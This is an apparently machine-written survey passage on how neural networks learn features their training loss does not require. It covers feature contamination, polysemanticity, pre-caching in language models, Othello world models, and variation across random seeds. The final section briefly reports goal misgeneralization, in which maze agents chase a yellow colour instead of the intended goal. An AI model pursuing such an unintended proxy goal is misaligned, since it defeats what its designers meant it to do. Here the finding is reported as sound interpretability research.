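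Zhang and colleagues prove the steps for wide networks and large numbers of features. After enough training, a constant share of the neurons fire for nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Their combined weight on the background features reaches the same order of magnitude as their combined weight on the core features, up to logarithmic factors. The loss approaches zero on new data of the same kind, but not on data with a shifted background. If the neurons are linear, every background weight stays about as small as it was at random initialization.

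Contamination helps during training. Grass makes the cow neurons fire more strongly for cows and the horse neurons for horses, so it amplifies whichever answer the core features support. But contamination can do harm when the background changes. Suppose the core features contribute 1 to a neuron's total input and the background features contribute 0.8, for a total of 1.8. In the paper's test data, the background features have negative strengths, so the total becomes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the animal is hard to see and its core features contribute only 0.7, the total falls below zero. The neuron then stops firing, and the classifier loses the evidence from its core features.

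Weight decay doesn't prevent this because it multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same factor, so it can't shrink the response to grass without also shrinking the response to the animal. The theorem covers only weak decay. With d₀ features and m neurons, the push from the data is of order d₀/m, and the decay coefficient may be at most of order d₀/m^1.01.

In simulations with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons, ReLU networks accumulated background weights and linear ones did not. The effect persisted with three other activation functions and with a nonlinear relation between the core features and the label. It also appeared in networks with trainable biases, the constants that most networks can add to a neuron's input. This suggests that the ReLU networks were not just using the always-positive background as a substitute for a bias, which the network in the proof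 lacks.

### Contamination in deep networks

It is harder to establish whether the same thing happens in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues studied this using distillation, in which they trained a student network to reproduce a teacher's final representations on the training images. The student had the same architecture as the teacher but random starting weights. Most of the teachers were CLIP models, image networks that OpenAI trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures and that work unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of image. The researchers then used linear probes to test both networks on eight datasets with distribution shifts: five variants of the ImageNet photograph collection, plus wildlife photographs, tissue slides and pictures in different styles.

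| Data and teacher | Familiar data, teacher → student | Shifted data, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.4 → 69.9 | 39.4 → 31.6 |
| ImageNet, largest CLIP ResNet | 80.2 → 79.7 | 60.6 → 48.3 |
| ImageNet, CLIP vision transformer | 79.4 → 73.6 | 57.6 → 37.1 |
| Tissue slides, CLIP vision transformer | 98.2 → 98.3 | 92.9 → 89.8 |
| Picture styles, CLIP ResNet-50 | 87.0 → 77.9 | 82.6 → 64.8 |
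| Wildlife, ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 | 49.3 → 32.3 | 32.5 → 13.8 |

(The figures are percent accuracy, except for wildlife, where they are F1 scores. The ImageNet figures for shifted data are averages over the five variants.)

The four ResNet students on ImageNet provide the clearest evidence. They came within 0.6 points of their teachers on ordinary test images but lost 8 to 12 points on shifted ones. The wildlife and picture-style students, and the vision transformer on ImageNet, were much worse than their teachers even on ordinary test images, so their gaps on shifted images are less informative.

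Copying a good representation on the training images therefore doesn't copy its behaviour on other images. The students learned only from the training images, so nothing constrained their response to anything absent from those images, just as nothing constrains a linear network's response to unobserved input directions. This could explain the result without contamination. Zhang and colleagues found more direct signs of contamination. When they added a red border, unrelated to the label, to the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the features of a ResNet trained on them took on visibly different colours. Neurons in the distilled networks also responded more selectively to particular classes than neurons in random networks did, and less selectively on shifted images. But the later blocks of ResNet-50 and every block of the vision transformer already had class-dependent activity before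 training, so learning doesn't account for all of the imbalance.

Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that broad pretraining doesn't remove irrelevant features but makes them linear, so that they no longer interfere with the relevant ones. They tested this on pictures in four styles, where style was the irrelevant feature. A linear probe for style had an error rate of 0.06 percent on the features of a CLIP vision transformer, 0.19 percent on those of a CLIP ResNet-50, and 1.02 percent on those of a ResNet-50 trained only on three of the styles. The networks' accuracy on the fourth style was 91.6, 85.7 and 76.5 percent, respectively. The networks with the lowest probe error generalised best, so a clearly represented irrelevant feature isn't harmful in itself. However, this is weak evidence because it comes from only three networks, which had different training data.

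### When either feature would do

Hermann and Lampinen also made two properties predict the label equally well, for example by giving every shape its own colour. In the trained networks, colour was then almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. When shape was paired with texture, shape was more decodable. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the less decodable property was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. Colour, shape and texture ranked in the same order of decodability in untrained networks.

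An experiment on strings of 32 bits supports the same conclusion, which is useful because a ranking of only three properties could match by coincidence. Half of the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one based on XOR. Before training, probes could read the easy feature with about 75 percent accuracy and the hard one only at chance. The hard feature matched the label in 90 percent of examples, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did. The trained networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 percent of the time. These features were not strictly redundant, because the hard one was the better predictor. The hard feature may also have been difficult to learn from only 256 training examples, and more data might have changed how much the networks relied on each feature.

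When the easy feature matched the label only 65 percent of the time, the networks still learned it first, then relied on it less as they learned the hard one. When the easy feature dominated, the hard one largely disappeared, and even nonlinear probes recovered it little better than linear probes trained on the same 2,048 examples. A single input bit could still be decoded with about 80 percent accuracy whether or not its feature predicted the label, so the networks had kept the hard feature's input bits but not their combination.

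Later work has developed theory about this tendency. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse the whole course of training for two-layer ReLU networks in which a shortcut competes with an XOR signal. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* proposes a single number for each feature, its strength, to predict which of two correlated features a classifier will follow once the two are no longer correlated. This strength depends on the classification method as well as the data. A bias towards easy functions doesn't explain every case, however. Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on inputs with random errors. For some parity-type functions, which generalise XOR to more inputs, the transformers still learned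 the rule that holds for error-free inputs. LSTMs, an older type of network, failed at this even when there were few errors.

### Equal accuracy, unequal strength

In the experiments so far, features competed to predict one label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. The network then needed every feature, but the task did not constrain how strongly or in what form it represented each one. They measured strength as the share of the variance in a layer's activations that a linear regression can predict from the feature's value.

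In the small network described earlier, the easy feature was the value of a single input bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The easy feature accounted for far more of the variance, and not only because the network learned it first. The network mastered the single bit almost at once, but the variance due to that bit kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature.

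To separate difficulty from learning order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. They then counted all the variance due to the hard feature's input bits, regardless of which combination of those bits the neurons represented. This adjustment alone also left a large gap, but combining it with training the hard feature first removed the gap. Hard features therefore look weaker partly because networks learn them later and partly because their variance is spread over several possible intermediate steps.

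Features present in 10 percent of examples were also weaker than equally difficult ones present in 50 percent, even though the networks output both with perfect accuracy. In transformers that output several features one after another, the earlier ones were generally stronger in the last layer before the output.

The direction of these biases varies. When trained to name an object's colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though shape was the slowest property to learn. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, gave hard features a slight advantage when combined with the Adam optimiser, but only late in training. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a concurrent study on more natural data, in which ResNets were trained on ImageNet and simpler features tended to appear earlier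 and affect the networks' decisions more.

Features that account for little of the variance in activations can still affect a network's output. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could reverse the network's answer for that feature on every test input without affecting its answer for the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because it occupied less variance. Keeping only the two directions of greatest variance, a common way to simplify activations, would have preserved the easy feature perfectly but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance.

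A feature's strength also affects what people can build on a network, as in the worked example with the unused weight g. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were good predictors, the classifiers relied much more on the easy feature.

These biases are averages over many seeds, so a property that the error does not constrain can still be similar across runs. Hard features seem less repeatable. Hermann and Lampinen compared the similarity matrices of separate runs on the Trifeature images, across layers and architectures. The correlation averaged 0.62 between networks trained to name shapes but only 0.41 between those trained to name textures, lower than between two untrained networks. Lampinen and colleagues found pairs of networks that computed the same hard features yet looked less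 similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

### Unrelated features on one neuron

Chance has a more visible role in *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to unrelated features such as dogs and aeroplanes. The usual explanation is that the data contain more features than a layer has neurons, so some features must share a neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further cause that operates even when the layer has more neurons than there are features.

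The research report *Incidental polysemanticity* uses a small network with n input features and m ≥ n hidden neurons. Each training input contains exactly one feature, which the network has to reproduce. Feature i has a vector Wᵢ of weights to the hidden neurons. When feature i is present, the output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). The network makes no errors if every vector has length 1 and no two vectors have a positive inner product. Training also penalizes the absolute size of the activations, with coefficient λ.

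The penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, while the push to reproduce the feature is proportional to the weight's current size. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the length of Wᵢ approaches 1, until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that had the largest weight at the random start.

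Two features have the same initial favourite neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them usually stops using the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU sets their negative inner product to zero, so they can share the neuron without interfering. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/4m. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. In experiments over this range of sizes, the number of shared neurons followed the predicted trend.

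In this network, one feature per neuron and two features per neuron give the same error and the same penalty, so sharing has no effect on the training objective. The random starting weights largely determine which features share a neuron, so another seed would generally produce different pairs.

A reader of the report objected that the result depends on no two features ever appearing in the same input. This objection is serious because if two features with opposite signs on the same neuron appear together, their contributions cancel and the network reproduces neither, so separating them would lower the training loss. The report replies that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. It also acknowledges that penalties on activations are uncommon, and leaves open whether nonlinear functions or normalisation layers create the same race in ordinary networks.

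Nobody yet knows how much of the polysemanticity in large models arises this way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models, but that a neuron's responses to several features do not reveal why it responds to them. Some apparent cases may not involve unrelated features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a language model's neuron for several concepts may share a word. For example, a neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks could be detecting the word "bank".

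## Tracing gradients: why language models learn features the next token does not need

A classifier gives one output per input, but a language model predicts the next token at every position in a text. At each position it computes activations layer by layer, and an operation called attention lets the computation at later positions use activations from earlier ones. A feature may therefore help predict a later token even if it does not help predict the next one. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, a feature at "to" that marks the subject as plural helps predict "are" but not the next word, "the".

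*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations for such features. Under *pre-caching*, training makes the model compute a feature at one position because later positions will use it. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that help with the next token happen to also help with later ones. Rofin and colleagues added circuit sharing, the effect of using the same weights at every position. They also found a way to measure how much each pathway contributes to a particular feature, including features they call useless because an optimal predictor of the next token does not need them.

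### Splitting the gradient

Take the activation vector r at one layer and one position i, and let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Ordinary training sends corrections back through r from the loss at position i and from the losses at all later positions that read r. Rofin and colleagues calculate each gradient a second time with r treated as a constant, so that no correction can pass through it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. If ∇L′ⱼ is the gradient with r held constant, the total gradient ∇L is the sum of three parts:

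direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇L′ᵢ

pre-cached = Σ(∇Lⱼ − ∇L′ⱼ), over all positions j after i

shared = Σ∇L′ⱼ, over all positions j

The split is exact because everything subtracted in the direct and pre-cached parts comes back in the shared part.

Suppose a model applies the same weight w at two positions, computing h₁ = wx₁ and h₂ = wx₂. The prediction at position 1 ignores h₁, and the prediction at position 2 is h₁ + h₂. If x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and w = 0.5, the prediction at position 2 is 1.5. With a target of 3, the error is −1.5, and the gradient of half the squared error with respect to w is −1.5 × (2 + 1) = −4.5. With h₁ held constant, the gradient is −1.5 × 1 = −1.5. For the feature h₁, the shared part is this −1.5, the pre-cached part is the remaining −4.5 − (−1.5) = −3, and the direct part is zero. Training improves h₁ even though the prediction at position 1 doesn't use it.

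The shared part is a remainder that contains every path avoiding r, including paths from the loss at position i itself that run through the activations of earlier positions. A large shared part is therefore weaker evidence for a particular mechanism than a large pre-cached part. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) splits each position's gradient more simply, into a part for that position's own prediction and a part that prepares information for later positions.

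### Adding up influence over a training run

A gradient describes one step, whereas a feature develops over thousands. Rofin and colleagues therefore start from the finished network, where they train a linear probe to find the feature's direction w. At any earlier moment in training, the *feature mismatch* is

R = ½(⟨w, r⟩ − ⟨w, r*⟩)²,

where r is the current activation vector for an input and r* is the finished network's. They calculate how quickly a small training step along each part of the gradient would reduce R, and add up the results over all training batches. A positive total means that this part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final value.

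Adam, a common optimiser, complicates the sum because it averages gradients over time and rescales them for each weight. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average for each of the three parts but rescale them all in the same way, so the parts still add up to Adam's step.

The method requires training the network twice in full. The first run produces the probe and the final activations, and the second uses the same starting weights and data order while measuring the influences. This is practical for small networks but hardly practical for large language models. The measure also tracks a single fixed direction, so it can miss a period when the network represented the feature along a different direction.

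### Removing each pathway

Rofin and colleagues first tried the split on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, ten random tokens are followed by ten drawn from the most frequent tokens so far. In Conditioned Majority, the second half is drawn from the tokens that most often followed the token A in the first half. A two-layer network can solve Conditioned Majority by marking every position that comes right after an A, then counting the tokens there. During the random half, neither the running majority nor the mark helps predict the next token.

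To remove pre-caching, they used Wu and colleagues' *myopic training*, which stops gradients from later losses from reaching the activations of earlier positions. To remove circuit sharing between the halves, they gave each half its own weights. The table shows accuracy on the first token after the random half, averaged over ten seeds.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
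| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate weights for each half | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No pre-caching | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Separate weights and no pre-caching | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Probes read both features least well from networks with neither pathway. In Majority, most of the influence during the random half came from the shared part of the gradient. Direct influence became dominant at the tenth token, where the next token starts to depend on the majority. Conditioned Majority can't be solved properly without pre-caching, because the mark is useful only at a later position. Circuit sharing did not always help on this task. Probes found the mark more easily in networks with separate weights, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary networks had learned a less robust shortcut.

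Wu and colleagues had already built a task that makes pre-caching even more speculative. The input is a series of random numbers. With probability p, the target at a position is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding inputs x, and otherwise it is the current input. Computing sin(10x) for the current input never helps at that position. At p = 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten targets depends on it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Two-layer transformers nevertheless computed it in advance. Their scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always predicting zero.

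### The squares of an Othello board

Othello has become the standard test because researchers can calculate exactly what a model should represent. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs against another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Researchers train a transformer, usually called OthelloGPT, on lists of moves alone, yet probes can read the board's state from its activations. Garg (2026) cautions in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score means little unless one knows how well simple properties of the input predict the same thing.

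Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as useful for the next move if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes decoded useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. The next table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the summed influence of each part of the gradient.

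| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared influences are positive. This explains both why the model represents these squares at all and why it represents them less well. In a separate run without pre-caching, training was unstable, the model predicted moves less accurately, and probes recovered much less of the board.

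These intervals come from a single seed, so they don't show how much the influences differ between runs. To save computing time, Rofin and colleagues measured only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and the results varied considerably between stages of the game. The test for usefulness can also miss useful squares because it changes one disc at a time. If two separate lines each make a move legal, changing a disc in one line leaves the move legal, so the test may count both discs as useless even though a model needs to know at least one of the lines.

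### Unrewarded at one position, rewarded over the game

A disc that makes no difference to the next move may affect which moves are legal ten turns later, so training on whole games rewards the model for knowing the disc's colour. The background in the feature contamination experiments, by contrast, carried no information about any correct output. A feature that represents the disc's colour therefore counts as unconstrained if one considers only the error on the next move, but not if one considers the error over the whole sequence.

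Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove a result for any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, including Othello. If a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the legal continuations of any length. Two states that differ in some legal continuation must therefore eventually lead to different predictions, so the model needs information that distinguishes them.

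The guarantee holds only for perfect prediction, and a model can predict almost perfectly while recording very little about the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into any column that isn't full until the whole grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh records nothing about the game, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of states. Real Othello models also predict imperfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability a standard OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to about 7 percent at move 58.

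Attention gives later positions access to all the earlier moves, so even a model that predicts perfectly could wait to work out a disc's colour until a prediction depends on it. In Wu and colleagues' sine task, a model that waits has to compute ten sines in a single layer, while one that prepares each sine in advance computes only one per position. The small transformers did much better when they prepared the sines in advance, but a network with more layers or neurons might manage without doing so. The full training objective constrains what information the model must eventually compute, and the model's limited capacity makes some places for computing it better than others.

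### A weaker record of the board

The weaker training signal for useless squares should lead models to confuse boards that differ only in such squares. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned pretrained models on 100 examples at a time. By comparing the labels that each model predicted for other move sequences, they scored how well it distinguished different boards, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. The four other kinds of network they tested showed the same gap.

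They also fine-tuned models to output the board itself. Some of the predicted boards contained errors but had exactly the same legal moves as the true board, so the models had recovered enough of the position to choose a next move.

The information that survives is still useful. The pretrained transformer could tell which colour had more discs, a question that involves every square, with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the same network trained from random weights. Rofin and colleagues argue that the direct part of the gradient explains the confusion between boards with the same legal moves. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not test whether changing the direct part changes the confusion.

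In 2024, Vafa and colleagues studied a different kind of fragility by comparing a model trained on championship games with one trained on random games. They tested whether each model allowed the same continuations after two openings that led to the same board. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. They then let the models play but replaced some of their moves with other legal ones.

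| Share of moves replaced at random | Valid games, trained on championship games | Valid games, trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |

Both models have the same gradient pathways, so the pathways alone can't explain the difference. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games rarely has to predict what follows an unusual one. Random games cover far more of the possibilities, so more features of the board affect the loss. Rofin and colleagues also trained their model on random games, which makes it closer to the sturdier of the two models. They therefore explain why a model blurs together boards with the same legal moves, but not why one collapses after a few unexpected moves.

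### Pre-caching in ordinary text

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten seeds, the loss averaged 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 without pre-caching, so the ordinary models typically gave the correct token about twice as much probability.

Syntactic features hardly depended on pre-caching. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on either kind of model, and the direct influence on these features was larger than the pre-cached influence at every layer. This may be because the grammatical role of the current word already helps to predict the next one. Pre-caching had more influence than direct learning on only one of the features tested, a token's position within the original story, and this happened in the two middle layers. The models had to infer this position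 because they saw only 64-token excerpts.

Wu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from pre-caching when they trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not read the activations of earlier positions at all. About 94 percent of the improvement from reading earlier positions was therefore available without pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In the Pythia family of models, the cost of removing pre-caching grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. (These models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the experiment measured how well they adapted to myopic training, not how they would have developed under it.)

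In these results, pre-caching doesn't simply matter more as models get larger, because the tiny story models lost far more without it than GPT-2 did. The two projects used different texts, and Rofin and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps. The texts might explain the difference, or pre-caching might matter more early in training or in networks with few layers, but nobody has tested these explanations separately.

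*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports evidence against the idea that language models mainly use their spare activity to prepare for later tokens. The researchers kept only the components at a position that supported its prediction and removed the rest, then repeated the test keeping an equally large random set. The current prediction was damaged only a quarter as much with the supporting components as with the random set, but predictions of the next sixteen tokens were damaged about equally in both cases. If the activity removed in the first test had been mainly preparation, the random set might have protected later predictions better. However, keeping a small random set would also remove most of whatever the model had stored for later tokens, so the test could miss much of this preparation.

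### Estimating the pathways in a finished model

For Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters in the version they studied, Rofin and colleagues had no training run to repeat. They worked out an approximation that needs only the final weights. They switch off a feature at position i and measure how much each later prediction changes, using the KL divergence. The score for a feature with direction w is

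Q(w) = (total change in predictions after the next token) / (change in the prediction of the next token).

A high score suggests pre-caching, and a low score suggests direct learning. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, so they also depend on how accurately its dictionary describes the model. After discarding those with little effect on any prediction, Rofin and colleagues ranked 14,565 features, with scores from 0.002 to about 13,700. The highest-scoring feature was described as terms for class and method definitions in program code, and the lowest-scoring as web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. A very high score does not necessarily reflect a large effect on later text, because the score is a ratio that also becomes very large when the change to the next token is close to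 zero.

Rofin and colleagues also added features to the model's activations while it generated text. Adding high-scoring features produced more code and punctuation. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens several positions ahead from the current activations. High-scoring features contributed less to these predictions than low-scoring ones. They take this as strong evidence that language models can predict later tokens mostly because of breadcrumbs. This conclusion is safest for information that a linear map can extract. For example, a feature that marks the start of a class definition could shape many later lines of code without indicating any particular token.

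The derivation of Q(w) assumes that the model already predicts its data perfectly and that switching off a feature changes the activations only slightly. It compares the direct and pre-cached parts of the gradient near the final weights, and leaves out circuit sharing. If pre-caching created a feature early in training and the model later used it for the next token, the feature would get a low score despite its origin.

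## Families of models trained from different seeds

The gradient measurements on Othello came from a single run. The most direct way to find out what depends on chance is to repeat the training, change only the seed, and compare the finished models. Any differences between them come from the random choices, while whatever they share probably follows from the data, the architecture and the training method. Researchers can do this with models far too complicated for exact theory, but each additional model requires another training run.

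Many language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large amount of text, and fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained network to a task. A fine-tuning seed determines much less than a pretraining seed, typically only the order of a smaller dataset and the initial weights of a new output layer. A family that varies only the fine-tuning seed takes far less compute to train, but all its members start with the features of the same pretrained network.

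### Similar averages, different answers

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a set of openly published language models, to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same English documents. The seed set the initial weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

Runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two models give the same answer to a share p of the questions, and chance alone would produce a share c, then

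κ = (p − c)/(1 − c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If four options are equally popular, two models agree by chance on 25 percent of the questions, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5 percent. Agreement with the first seed peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models began with the same wrong default answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

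They also trained linear probes for seven properties of text: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names, semantic tags, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), sentiment and topic. The probes' scores rose at about the same time in every run and ended at similar levels for models of the same size, as one would expect for features that help to predict text. But each model had its own probes, which could find the information in whatever form that model held it, so the scores suggest that the runs contain similar amounts of this information but don't show whether they represent it in the same way.

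Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in training loss and a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Statistics of these models' weights, such as their overall size and spread, departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete.

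In a larger case, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2024) trained ten models with the seven-billion-parameter architecture of Meta's Llama 2, each on 210 billion tokens, varying only the initial weights. On HellaSwag, a test of about 10,000 questions about how a situation continues, the final models averaged 70.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The standard deviation was 2.0 points on COPA, but COPA has only 100 questions, so each question is worth a whole point.

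An average score can hide changes in the probabilities behind it. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of models from different seeds. The models first became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, while smaller ones never reconverged. Frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare words and content words. Grammar also seems fairly stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical pattern and training setup. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a learning score from 0 to 1, but the gap was above 0.16 in a tenth of the combinations.

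### Sentence pairs that split a hundred fine-tunings

The best-known cases in which seeds lead to different behaviour date from 2019 to 2023 and involve models that are small by current standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the data order and the initial weights of the output layer.

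On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two models gave the same label to 93 percent of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on HANS, which checks whether models judge by shared words instead of sentence structure. In one of its thirty categories, the two sentences have the same words with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor," so neither implies the other. Accuracy there ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing gives 50. In another category, it ranged from 4 to 76 percent. The models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main groups of categories, and nearly all the spread was in the group where shared words suggest the wrong answer.

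Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, showed that this split corresponds to a division in weight space. They took the weights θ_A and θ_B of two of McCoy and colleagues' models and calculated the loss L of the mixtures αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1. The barrier between the models is the largest value of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)),

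which measures how far the loss of a mixture rises above the weighted average of the two original losses. Barriers were low between models that did well on the word-overlap test, and also low between models that did badly. Between a good and a bad model they were high.

The models therefore fell into two basins, regions of weight space where mixing the weights of two models keeps the loss low. Models in the larger basin tended to use sentence structure, though they sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from it. Models in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters when they fine-tuned BERT to detect duplicate questions. Runs near the boundary between these clusters sometimes moved towards the larger one during training, but runs near the centre of either cluster became more firmly separated, so longer training would probably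 not have changed their strategy.

A barrier alone doesn't prove that two networks compute different things, because reordering the neurons of one network can also create one. Reordering is unlikely to be the cause here, since all the models started from the same pretrained weights, with their neurons already matched. The two clusters also performed somewhat differently on ordinary MNLI data. The training task may therefore have slightly favoured one strategy, which would make the choice between them only approximately unconstrained.

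### Gender associations and the pretraining seed

To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and measured the correlation between the difference in ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation. They made a similar measurement on a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to.

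Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the standard version of BERT 25 times and measured the same kind of correlation for pronouns. They froze the pretrained networks and trained five small classifiers on top of each.

| Family and task | Performance on the task | Correlation with employment statistics |
|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues, sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
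| D'Amour and colleagues, pronouns | 96.0 to 96.5% | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Sellam and colleagues, pronouns | 62.6 ± 1.2% | 0.1 to 0.7 |

(Sellam and colleagues measured accuracy on the special sentences of the bias test, which partly explains why it is lower.)

In D'Amour and colleagues' family, the strength of the gender association was only weakly related to accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08, so a model could be accurate without a strong association. Fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. The F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining runs with the variation within them, would be about 1 if the pretraining seed had no effect. It was 9.7 for sentence similarity and 7.9 for pronouns. Pretraining therefore determined some of how the fine-tuned models handled gender, before they were trained on either task.

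Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they attribute them to unreliable tests, some with few or poorly written items. Unreliable testing could also explain Sellam and colleagues' results, since their test covers only 60 occupations. However, they found that the pretraining seed made a large contribution beyond that of the five classifiers.

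D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medicine. They trained ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The classifiers' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on ordinary test images. The smaller number of images from that camera type did not easily explain the difference.

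### Maze agents and colour channels

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents generally went to the gem, as if they had learned to look for the colour instead of the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using a simpler maze where training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

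Most of the first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. All had learned through the same procedure with different seeds, and most still moved through the maze efficiently.

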